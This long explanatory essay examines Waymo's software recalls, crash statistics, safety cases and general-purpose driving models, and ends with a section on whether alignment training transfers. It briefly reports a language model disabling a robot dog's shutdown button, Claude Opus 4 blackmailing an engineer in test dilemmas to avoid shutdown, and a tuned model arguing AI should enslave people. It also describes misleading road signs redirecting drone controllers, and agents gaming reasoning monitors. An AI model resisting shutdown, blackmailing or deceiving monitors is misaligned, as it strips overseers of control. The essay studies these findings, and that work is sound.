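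Even if most of the incidents happened after the repair, the weekly rate could have risen or fallen, depending on when NHTSA stopped counting. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished the repair. Suppose NHTSA counted 100 incidents, 40 in those nine weeks and 60 afterward. If the count continued until November 2026, the rate fell from more than four incidents a week to just over one. If it ended in late January, ten weeks after the repair, the rate rose to six a week.

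The public evidence shows that the repair didn't end the problem, but not whether it made the problem smaller. Austin's count rose only from 19 to 23 between late November and late January, so most of the incidents after the repair must have come from elsewhere or from later months. According to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, NHTSA had given Waymo until 20 January to document similar incidents, so the agency may know of many that no school district recorded.

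### The flooded lane

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into it. This was mainly a failure of the goal, because the sensors had supplied the information the car needed, but the software treated possibly deep water as a reason to slow down when it should have stopped the car.

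On the same day, Waymo began using weather restrictions and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. It later recalled 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter sent three weeks after the incident, says the final remedy was still under development. Transport Topics reports that Waymo was working on extra software safeguards.

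The interim measure changed the operational design domain but not the car's response to floodwater. This is a sensible way to protect passengers, and it worked quickly because Waymo could list most of the roads and weather conditions that mattered. But it depends on accurate forecasts and maps. A car that encounters water from a burst pipe on a dry day could still make the same mistake.

### Closed freeway lanes

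Waymo has had more trouble with construction zones on freeways. In April 2026, its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones six times. The company restricted freeway driving until it had taken steps to make its cars better at recognizing closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way.

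According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. For example, a car might move away from a slow lorry by steering through a gap in the cones. Waymo improved the software's ability to recognise construction zones, gave them higher priority, and made its cars slow down if they might be in one. By 29 June, every car that could operate without a driver had the new software.

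The problem recurred in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) describes two of the events that led to the ban. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101. The next day, a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and a video of it spread on social media.

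From 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from all its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* quotes the state as saying that these incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Waymo also suspended freeway trips in other states and recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, but had no final repair to offer. On the same day, it announced a separate recall for cars that hadn't stayed stopped when police used hand signals, a problem it had already fixed.

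It isn't clear whether the autumn incidents had the same cause as those in May. Construction zones vary widely, and a car that recognises one arrangement of cones and signs may fail to recognise another. Simpler objects have been easier to deal with. Waymo issued a recall in 2024 after a car hit a utility pole, and another in 2025 because its cars had trouble detecting chains and gates. Husch Blackwell's *NHTSA closes Waymo investigation*, a law firm's account, says these recalls helped persuade NHTSA to close an investigation without further action.

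### Goals and information

The table separates what was wrong with each car's goal from what was wrong with its information.

| Case | Fault in the goal | Fault in the information |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Wait a second before braking hard, and brake gently if a crash is unavoidable | The software kept reclassifying the pedestrian and losing track of her path |
| Cruise, 2023 | Pull over after a minor impact, with no check for a person underneath | The software mistook where the impact was |
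| Waymo and school buses, autumn 2025 | Clearing the way ranked above staying stopped | New predictions suggested that the car was blocking another vehicle |
| Waymo and a school bus, January 2026 | None known | A remote assistant said that the signals were off |
| Waymo and a flooded lane, 2026 | Slow down for possible deep water, but don't stop | None reported |
| Waymo and construction zones, May 2026 | Avoiding other hazards ranked too high | The software sometimes failed to recognise the zone |

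The claim that real failures are failures of the goal is therefore about half right. In five of the six cases, someone could have stated the goal better, but in most of those five the car also had wrong information, and correcting either fault might have prevented the harm. All six cases also attracted investigators, so we can't use them to estimate what proportion of all failures involve the goal.

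None of the six is clearly a case of goal misgeneralisation. Waymo's reports describe what the software "prioritised" but not whether engineers wrote those priorities or the software learned them from data. If it learned them, the school-bus fault could resemble the delivery drone's driveway habit more than its playground flight. Because outsiders don't know where the priorities came from, it is harder for them to judge whether rewriting one has removed the fault or only corrected the software's behaviour in the cases engineers tried.

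The faults in these goals were also fairly ordinary. Each car was pursuing something sensible, such as keeping out of a bus's way, when something else mattered more. Even the rolling stops that Tesla's engineers chose to allow copied a common human habit. These cases support the view that stating a narrow goal is hard, but they provide little evidence about systems that pursue a goal nobody would recognise.

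### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars have a very good crash record despite the recalls. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin through January 2025.

The researchers compared Waymo's crashes, taken from the reports that companies must send to NHTSA, with police-reported crashes involving human drivers, matched for location, type of road and type of vehicle. They counted crashes regardless of fault and sorted them into 11 types. In crashes between two or more vehicles at junctions, Waymo had 96% fewer that caused an injury and 91% fewer in which an airbag inflated than the human drivers did. It also had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer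 that injured cyclists. None of the 11 types was significantly more common among Waymo's cars.

This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes on city streets. The researchers work for Waymo, but the crash reports are public. WBHM notes that independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the company's claim that its cars are safer than human drivers. Comparisons of minor crashes are less reliable than those of serious ones, because people don't report every scrape to the police.

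Waymo has since reported that its cars had driven over 170 million miles by June 2026, with 13 times fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had (The American Bazaar, *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones*, 2026). That is a reduction of about 92%. Rivers cites a more recent Waymo claim of 95%.

The crash record and the recalls are compatible because a car can behave dangerously without crashing. A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash count, even if a child was about to step out. The peer-reviewed study also excluded freeways, where Waymo began to offer rides more widely only in late 2025, so the good record on city streets is not evidence about construction zones on freeways.

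In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the car had braked from about 17 mph to less than 6 mph, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. But *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) shows that NHTSA is asking whether the car was cautious enough beforehand, given that it was drop-off time and other children were nearby. Even if the car reacted faster than a person could, it may have been going too fast to begin with, compared with a careful driver.

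### Counting deaths

Deaths are so rare that even a large fleet takes years to provide good evidence about them. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, worked out how many miles would be enough. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles that people drove. If a fleet of self-driving cars has the same death rate, F, the chance that it drives n miles without a death is

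(1 − F)ⁿ ≈ e^(−F × n)

To be 95% confident that the fleet is at least as safe as human drivers, this chance has to be no more than 5%. With F = 1.09 / 100,000,000, that gives

n = −ln(0.05) / F = 3.0 / 0.0000000109 = about 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover this distance. A fleet that drives two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in late 2025, would cover it in a little over two and a half years.

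The calculation assumes that nobody dies. One death raises the distance to about 435 million miles. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has only a 5% chance of passing the test by covering 275 million miles without a death, and even one with a fifth of the human death rate has only a 55% chance. Measuring a death rate close to the human one to within 20% takes about 8.8 billion miles, or 85 years at two million miles a week.

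Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the other vehicles. The Waymo could hardly have prevented this, but a comparison that counts every crash has to include it. With so few deaths, including or excluding one crash can change the result considerably.

More frequent events provide evidence much sooner. Between 25 September and 14 November 2025, Waymo's fleet drove about 14 million miles and received the 12 citations related to the school-bus fault, or one every 1.2 million miles. By the same formula, about 3.6 million miles without a citation would have given 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. The fleet drove that far in less than two weeks, although school holidays and buses without cameras would slow the real test. For the Cruise fault, which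 the company expected to cause a similar crash every 10 million to 100 million miles, the distance would be 30 million to 300 million miles.

The calculation also assumes that a fleet's software stays the same. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that engineers would have to start counting miles again after each change, and the school-bus fault shows why. In practice, companies add up miles from many versions. This is reasonable if most updates make the cars safer or change little, but it gives a false sense of security about an update that makes them less safe.

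### What safety cases add

Companies have to decide whether to release a car, or an update, long before they can count deaths. A safety case helps because other people can look for gaps in its argument. It starts with a claim, divides it into smaller ones, and gives evidence for each. Suppose the claim is that a car stays stopped for a school bus until the bus turns off its signals. The smaller claims might be:

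- The sensors detect the lights and the stop arm in rain, darkness and low sun.
- Nothing except avoiding a collision takes priority over staying stopped.
- The car stays where it is if a remote assistant's answer conflicts with its cameras.
- Engineers check all of this again before every software update.

The second claim could have led someone to notice the feature for clearing the way, and the fourth could have led someone to test it with the new predictions. The third could have prevented the incident on 12 January. Such a list is easy to write after the event, though. In September 2025, an engineer would have had to think of school buses among hundreds of other situations.

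UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, is meant to reduce this problem by listing many hazards that a safety case should address. It also requires companies to keep checking the safety case against what happens on the road. Each claim should have a measurement that would show if it were false, such as how often a car moves off while a school bus's stop arm is out. The company can then spot a problem before anyone is hurt, and relies less on rare deaths as evidence.

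Safety cases can also give a false sense of security, because the people who write them usually want to show that their product is safe. In 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Its makers had completed its safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the safety case had missed serious fire hazards, partly because those involved assumed that an aircraft with a long record of safe flying must be safe. A self-driving car company whose cars have driven 100 million miles safely could easily make the same mistake.

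A safety case is therefore most useful when people outside the company can read and challenge it. Much of the detail in self-driving cars is commercially sensitive, so the public usually sees only an outline of the argument. How well the new UN regulation works will depend partly on whether regulators have enough engineers to find the weak points in these arguments.

### How far to trust repair

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people can find and correct failures in systems like these. Waymo traced the school-bus fault to a specific software conflict within weeks and updated its whole fleet in 13 days. It reported no injuries from that fault or from the closed lanes in the autumn. Its crash record is far better than human drivers', so the remaining faults are exceptions in a system that mostly works.

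But the repairs have been less reliable than the sceptics' argument suggests. Cars kept passing school buses after the repair in November 2025, and kept entering construction zones after two rounds of corrections. The main protection for people on the freeways was the decision to take the cars off them. Withdrawing cars in this way causes little disruption, since passengers can use other roads and the company loses some business. Withdrawing a system that hospitals or power grids had come to depend on would be much more disruptive.

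Somebody also has to notice a failure before it can be repaired. A television station broadcast the Atlanta incident, and Austin's school buses carry cameras that film passing cars. Waymo also monitors its own fleet and found the first known case that way. A district without cameras would have had much less evidence to give NHTSA. There was plenty of video of the Cruise crash, but regulators learned the full story late because the company wasn't open about it.

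The harm also has to be small enough to allow another attempt. Waymo could learn from the first known school-bus incident without anyone being injured, but a child could have been crossing. In Tempe, the failure that led Uber to change its software killed Elaine Herzberg. Even then, the harm was limited to one crash, and Uber could take the rest of its cars off the road that week. People would have much less chance to repair a fault that caused a disaster the first time, or that stayed hidden until it was in every copy of a system they couldn't switch off.

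## General-purpose models in cars and drones, and the methods that carry over

Companies now build some car and robot software on general models, so a hidden fault in one model could end up in many kinds of machine. A vision-language-action model takes in images and text and outputs commands for movement. Developers usually make one by training a general model further on recordings of driving or other physical tasks, so it has learned about much more than the task it performs.

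On 3 December 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) extended Alpamayo, its family of driving models, to humanoids, four-legged robots and industrial vehicles. The robot version follows instructions in ordinary language, but engineers still have to adapt it to different bodies and settings. NVIDIA also combined a version tuned for rough ground with the original driving model. The combined model regained some accuracy on roads, which suggests that the tuning had reduced it.

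Cars and drones built on general-purpose models have broad knowledge but can do only a few things. A car's model may contain facts about chemistry, but it outputs only a path and perhaps some text. Cars have differed from general agents partly because their software had almost no information about the people overseeing it. That difference may shrink because general-purpose models learn from text that describes regulators, crash tests and simulators, but cars will still be limited in what they can do.

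### From camera frames to a path

*Training Cars to Reason* lists what goes into Alpamayo-R1, the 2025 version: two seconds of video from each of four cameras, the car's recent movement and any text commands. The model puts out a written reason and a path for the next 6.4 seconds. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes the steps in between:

1. A vision-language model processes the images, the recent movement and a text prompt.
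2. It writes a "chain of causation", which links a driving decision to its cause, such as slowing down because a traffic light is red.
3. A second network, the action expert, starts from random numbers and refines them in several steps into values for acceleration and curvature. The software converts these into a path.

The action expert receives the first model's internal activity for both the images and the written reason, so it can plan a path from the images while relying little on the written reason.

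Developers train the action expert by mixing random noise with what a driver really did:

mixture = (1 − t) × noise + t × recorded action

Here t is a random number between 0 and 1. The network learns to predict the recorded action minus the noise, which is the direction from the noise to the action. Suppose the driver braked at 2 m/s², so the recorded acceleration is −2. If the noise is +1 and t = 0.5, the mixture is −0.5 and the correct direction is −2 − 1 = −3. Following that direction for the remaining half gives −0.5 + 0.5 × (−3) = −2, the recorded acceleration.

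This is a form of imitation learning. The vision-language model learns separately, by copying example explanations. Each part can do well on its own target even if the two parts disagree.

Alpamayo 2 Super, one of the latest driving models, has 34 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and uses up to seven cameras. Developers can use it to label data or to teach smaller models. Its paths were hardly more accurate than those of an earlier model, Alpamayo 1.5 Nano. NVIDIA reports that the best of six paths was on average 0.911 metres from the recorded one, compared with 0.916 for the earlier model. In a simulator, its score rose from 1.37 to 1.50, but the margins of error overlap. It improved more clearly at answering questions about driving scenes, where its score rose from 74.2 to 79.2. Broader knowledge therefore seems to have helped less with driving than with describing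 it.

The small version, Alpamayo 2 Edge, has 2 billion parameters and can run inside a car. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) reports that the model writes out its reasoning only when needed and takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to plan a path from camera images. A car at 50 km/h travels up to 2.6 metres in that time.

### Waymo's use of Gemini

Waymo gives a general model a smaller role. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes two parts that process the scene. One combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. The other is a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Gemini, Google's general model, and then tuned on its own driving data. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear, the first part may detect no obstacle in that lane, while the second can prompt the car to turn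 around. Both parts feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. A diagram in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) lists written rationales among the language model's outputs.

The full system is too big for a car, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to reproduce what it does. A separate program, which also uses AI, then checks every path against physical limits and traffic laws, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Waymo rejects the pure end-to-end design because the decisions of such a system are hard to understand, but Waymo researchers have tried something close to it in EMMA, a research model based on Gemini. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* shows that EMMA turns images, a route command and the car's recent movement into points on a path.

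Passengers can also talk to Gemini in some Waymo cars, but Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) says this assistant is entirely independent of the driving software.

Broad knowledge may make a car more likely to respond correctly, but it doesn't guarantee that it will. In August 2026, Waymo gave a police officer's hand signals as an example of what vision-language models help a car understand. Less than three months later, it announced a recall of cars that hadn't stayed stopped for such signals.

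### When the stated reason and the path disagree

A written reason could make faults in a car's goal much easier to find. If a car drove past a school bus and its log gave the reason as "clear the way for the bus", engineers would know where to look for the fault, provided the log was true.

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely reasoning and action are linked in four driving models. One test compared mentions of moving left or right in a model's reasoning with the side on which its path ended. ORION, one of the models, mentioned a direction too rarely to assess.

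| Model | Test scenes | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) |
| AutoVLA | PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-R1 | PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) |

For the two Alpamayo models, the stated direction was about as informative as a coin toss.

In another test, the researchers edited the reasons, for example by changing "nudge left" to "nudge right", and had the models plan again. This moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by an average of 0.64 metres more than a harmless rewording did. Blanking the cameras moved it by 3.28 metres, so the images mattered much more than the words. On the same scenes, AutoVLA's path moved only 0.26 metres when the researchers rewrote the decision, but 0.67 metres when they deleted the text. AutoVLA's path therefore depended little on what the text said, even though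 it usually went in the stated direction. The images may have determined both the text and the path.

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on the model, describes using reinforcement learning to make the model's reasons consistent with its driving. Manalu and colleagues tested a version of R1 without this stage and the later Alpamayo 1.5, which had been through reinforcement learning. The later model's path responded more to changes in the wording, but it was no more likely to end on the stated side.

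The figures for left and right may exaggerate the problem. On a road that bends to the right, a car can move left within its lane and still finish to the right of where it was heading. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, avoided this by comparing each path with the lane. They examined 150 of Alpamayo 1.5's reasons and judged 50 unreliable, mostly because the reason didn't fit the scene. For example, one reason described a vehicle in the next lane as directly ahead. Reasons for following another vehicle were reliable in 40 of 52 cases, but reasons for changing lanes were reliable in only 16 of 42.

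Of the 100 reliable reasons, 74 matched the planned path. Seven of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 matching paths. A program that compares reasons with paths could therefore catch many dangerous plans before the car follows them, but Yu and colleagues found that it would also raise many false alarms and miss some unsafe plans. They chose the scenes for variety, so these rates don't apply to ordinary driving.

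A model can get better at driving without giving better reasons for what it does. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) compared 200 outputs from Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning, and found that the paths often improved while the reasons stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a critic, Pinocchio, to check whether the description fits the scene, the justification fits the description, the chosen manoeuvre fits the justification, and the path fits both. Rewarding a driving model for passing these checks improved its score for faithful reasoning by 4% over the usual method of aligning reasons with actions. It also made the model 1.6 times as responsive to rare, artificially altered scenes.

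Foutter and colleagues point out that a model could pass every check and still choose its path in a way that its stated reasons don't describe. An honest account of a decision must give consistent reasons, but consistency doesn't prove that the account is honest. *Commit2Drive* (2026) notes that guaranteed limits still come mainly from rule-based programs outside the planning model. Waymo has also put its check outside the planning model.

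### Language models in command of drones and robots

A drone operator could tell a language model to "keep away from the school until four o'clock", and the model could turn this into a no-fly zone with an end time. An ordinary autopilot would then fly the route. This makes a goal easier to state and change. In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a prize contest worth up to $100 million for similar software on a larger scale, which would turn a commander's plain-language orders into instructions for groups of drones.

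A model that follows written instructions may also follow misleading ones. Researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Johns Hopkins University showed that misleading signs within view of a drone or car could redirect the vision-language model controlling it. A sign could, for example, make a drone looking for an emergency landing site choose an unsafe one. A conventional planner that doesn't read signs doesn't have this weakness.

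Safety benchmarks for robots test whether a model recognises that a physical task is dangerous. SafeAgentBench gives language models 750 household tasks in a simulator, some of them hazardous. The most cautious system tested refused only 10% of the hazardous tasks that were described in detail. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, released in 2025 and unrelated to DARPA's programme of the same name, tests whether models can judge if actions are desirable, using cases based partly on hospital injury reports. The best result, 84.3% agreement with people, came from a model that had a list of written rules.

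These scores come from older models, and newer ones may well do better. The scores also measure different skills. A model can correctly say, when asked, that a pan of oil shouldn't go near a flame, and still put it there as one step of a cooking task.

A physical machine controlled by a general model can also resist shutdown. In a 2026 laboratory demonstration, Palisade Research had a language model run a robot dog on patrol. In some trials, after the model saw a person press a shutdown button, it changed the robot's code so that the button didn't work. A drone's maker could prevent this by denying the model access to the shutdown program.

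### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon publicly disputed whether general models should control weapons. The Pentagon wanted four leading AI companies to let the military use their models for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

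Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to make it remove its safeguards. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*, reports that a $200 million contract was at risk. Anthropic still refused, and on 4 March the Pentagon formally notified it of the designation, which Rosen (2026) calls unprecedented for an American company.

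ASIS International's *Anthropic Refusal* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought autonomous weapons might become critical to national defence, but that today's frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. Wildeford, in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, adds that current AI doesn't reliably carry out a commander's intent in battle and that an enemy could sabotage it. Both arguments apply even if the model has no hidden goals. A model that mistakes a bus for a missile launcher is unfit for the job even if its goal is exactly what the commander wants.

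The Pentagon denied wanting AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons without human involvement. US policy doesn't ban autonomous weapons, though, so a contract for all lawful purposes could have covered them. The two sides were arguing partly about who sets the limits. A government can reasonably object when a supplier decides which lawful missions its forces may carry out. But the supplier knows the most about how its product fails, and aircraft makers tell air forces what loads and speeds their aircraft can't withstand.

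### From games and oil rigs to general models

Learning from human preferences is the clearest case of a method moving from narrow systems to general ones. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the one that looked better. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 of these comparisons, although nobody had written a reward for backflips. In the driving game Enduro, a car learned from about 1,300 comparisons to keep level with other cars instead of overtaking them.

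In the racing game Enduro, an AI agent learned to overtake better from people's choices than from the game's own score. An untrained agent almost never passes another car by luck, so the score gave it little to learn from, but people rewarded it for getting closer to passing one. OpenAI later used the same basic method to train InstructGPT and ChatGPT.

One of the method's faults also appeared early. When the researchers stopped collecting new comparisons during training, the program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept the ball in play almost indefinitely. Once the program's behaviour had changed, the learned reward no longer matched what people wanted. Chatbot developers face the same problem when a model learns to produce answers that its reward model scores too highly.

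This transfer is well established, but it only partly supports Casper's prediction that work on applications such as cars will help with general AI. The researchers used games and simulated robots as inexpensive stand-ins for harder problems, not to improve a product, and no carmaker's safety work was involved.

Safety cases came from industries including nuclear power, offshore oil and railways. AISI and several AI companies have adopted the idea for general models. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out four kinds of argument a developer could make: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, it is trustworthy, or other trustworthy AI systems vouch for it. The first argument can't be adapted to cars, since any car can kill someone, and it gets weaker for general models as they improve. Developers of general models can therefore reuse the form of a safety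 case but not most of the evidence that goes into one, and it isn't yet clear how much such documents reduce the danger from these models.

### From general models to cars

More methods have recently moved in the other direction, from language models to driving. Direct preference optimisation began in 2023 as a way to tune language models, and developers now use it on driving models. VL-DPO's better human ratings suggest that the method works for planned paths. Developers have also borrowed group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematics models in 2024. In GRPO, a model produces several answers to the same problem, and training favours those that score above the group's average. The driving system WorkDrive uses GRPO to reward agreement between its stated manoeuvre and its path.

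Chatbot developers often use one AI model to grade another, and NVIDIA does the same with AlpaJudge, which it calibrated against people's judgements. While developing Alpamayo 2 Edge, NVIDIA used AlpaJudge's scores to choose training examples and as rewards. NVIDIA also reports that reinforcement learning in a simulator that reacts to the car improved the model's driving score by 48.9%.

Most of this evidence comes from recorded scenes and simulators. Waymo's cars carry passengers with help from a Gemini-trained model, but their crash record also reflects the sensors, maps and path checks, so it can't show how much the general model contributed.

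### How far alignment training carries

A method can carry over between systems even if the behaviour it produces doesn't. Tuning a car and a chatbot on people's preferences uses similar mathematics, but a car that has learned to give cyclists room hasn't learned anything about honesty. Even within a single general model, the effects of alignment training may not carry over from one situation to another.

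*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this with fictional dilemmas in which a model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. According to Anthropic's summary, quoted in the paper, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of cases, while every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score.

Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that training on good responses cut the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, and that adding the ethical reasoning behind those responses cut it to 3%. Three million tokens (pieces of words) of examples in which the model advised people about their own dilemmas worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test. Training on cases like the test improved the score on that test, but not the results of separate audits.

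*Teaching Claude why* reports that training on Anthropic's written principles for Claude, together with stories about well-behaved AI, reduced the misbehaviour more than threefold, even though neither the principles nor the stories resembled the test. This is good evidence that some alignment training carries over from one kind of text to another. It is weaker evidence about real situations, because the model may also have become better at recognising such dilemmas as tests.

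Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was less encouraging in his *Interpretability team priorities update* of December 2026. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two findings are compatible because some kinds of training generalize much more widely than others. A good score on one test isn't enough to tell which kind a developer has used.

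Unwanted behaviour can spread from one task to others more easily than a model's trainers expect. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure computer code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, and sometimes argued that AI should enslave people. A company that tunes a general model on drivers' habits, including rolling stops, should therefore also test how the model behaves in tasks other than driving.

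These results mean that developers who tune a general model to drive a car can't assume its earlier alignment training will survive the tuning, or will apply to steering if it does, so they have to measure both. They can measure the steering fairly well, because a path is easy to compare with a lane, a rule or a recording.

That also makes driving a promising place to study whether a model's stated reasons are true. A critic like Pinocchio, or a monitor like the one Yu and colleagues built, might one day help people supervise general agents, but both groups have tested their tools only on driving. A general agent's stated reason may concern a plan that lasts for days, with no lane to compare it with, and the agent may understand the monitor well enough to write reasons that will pass.
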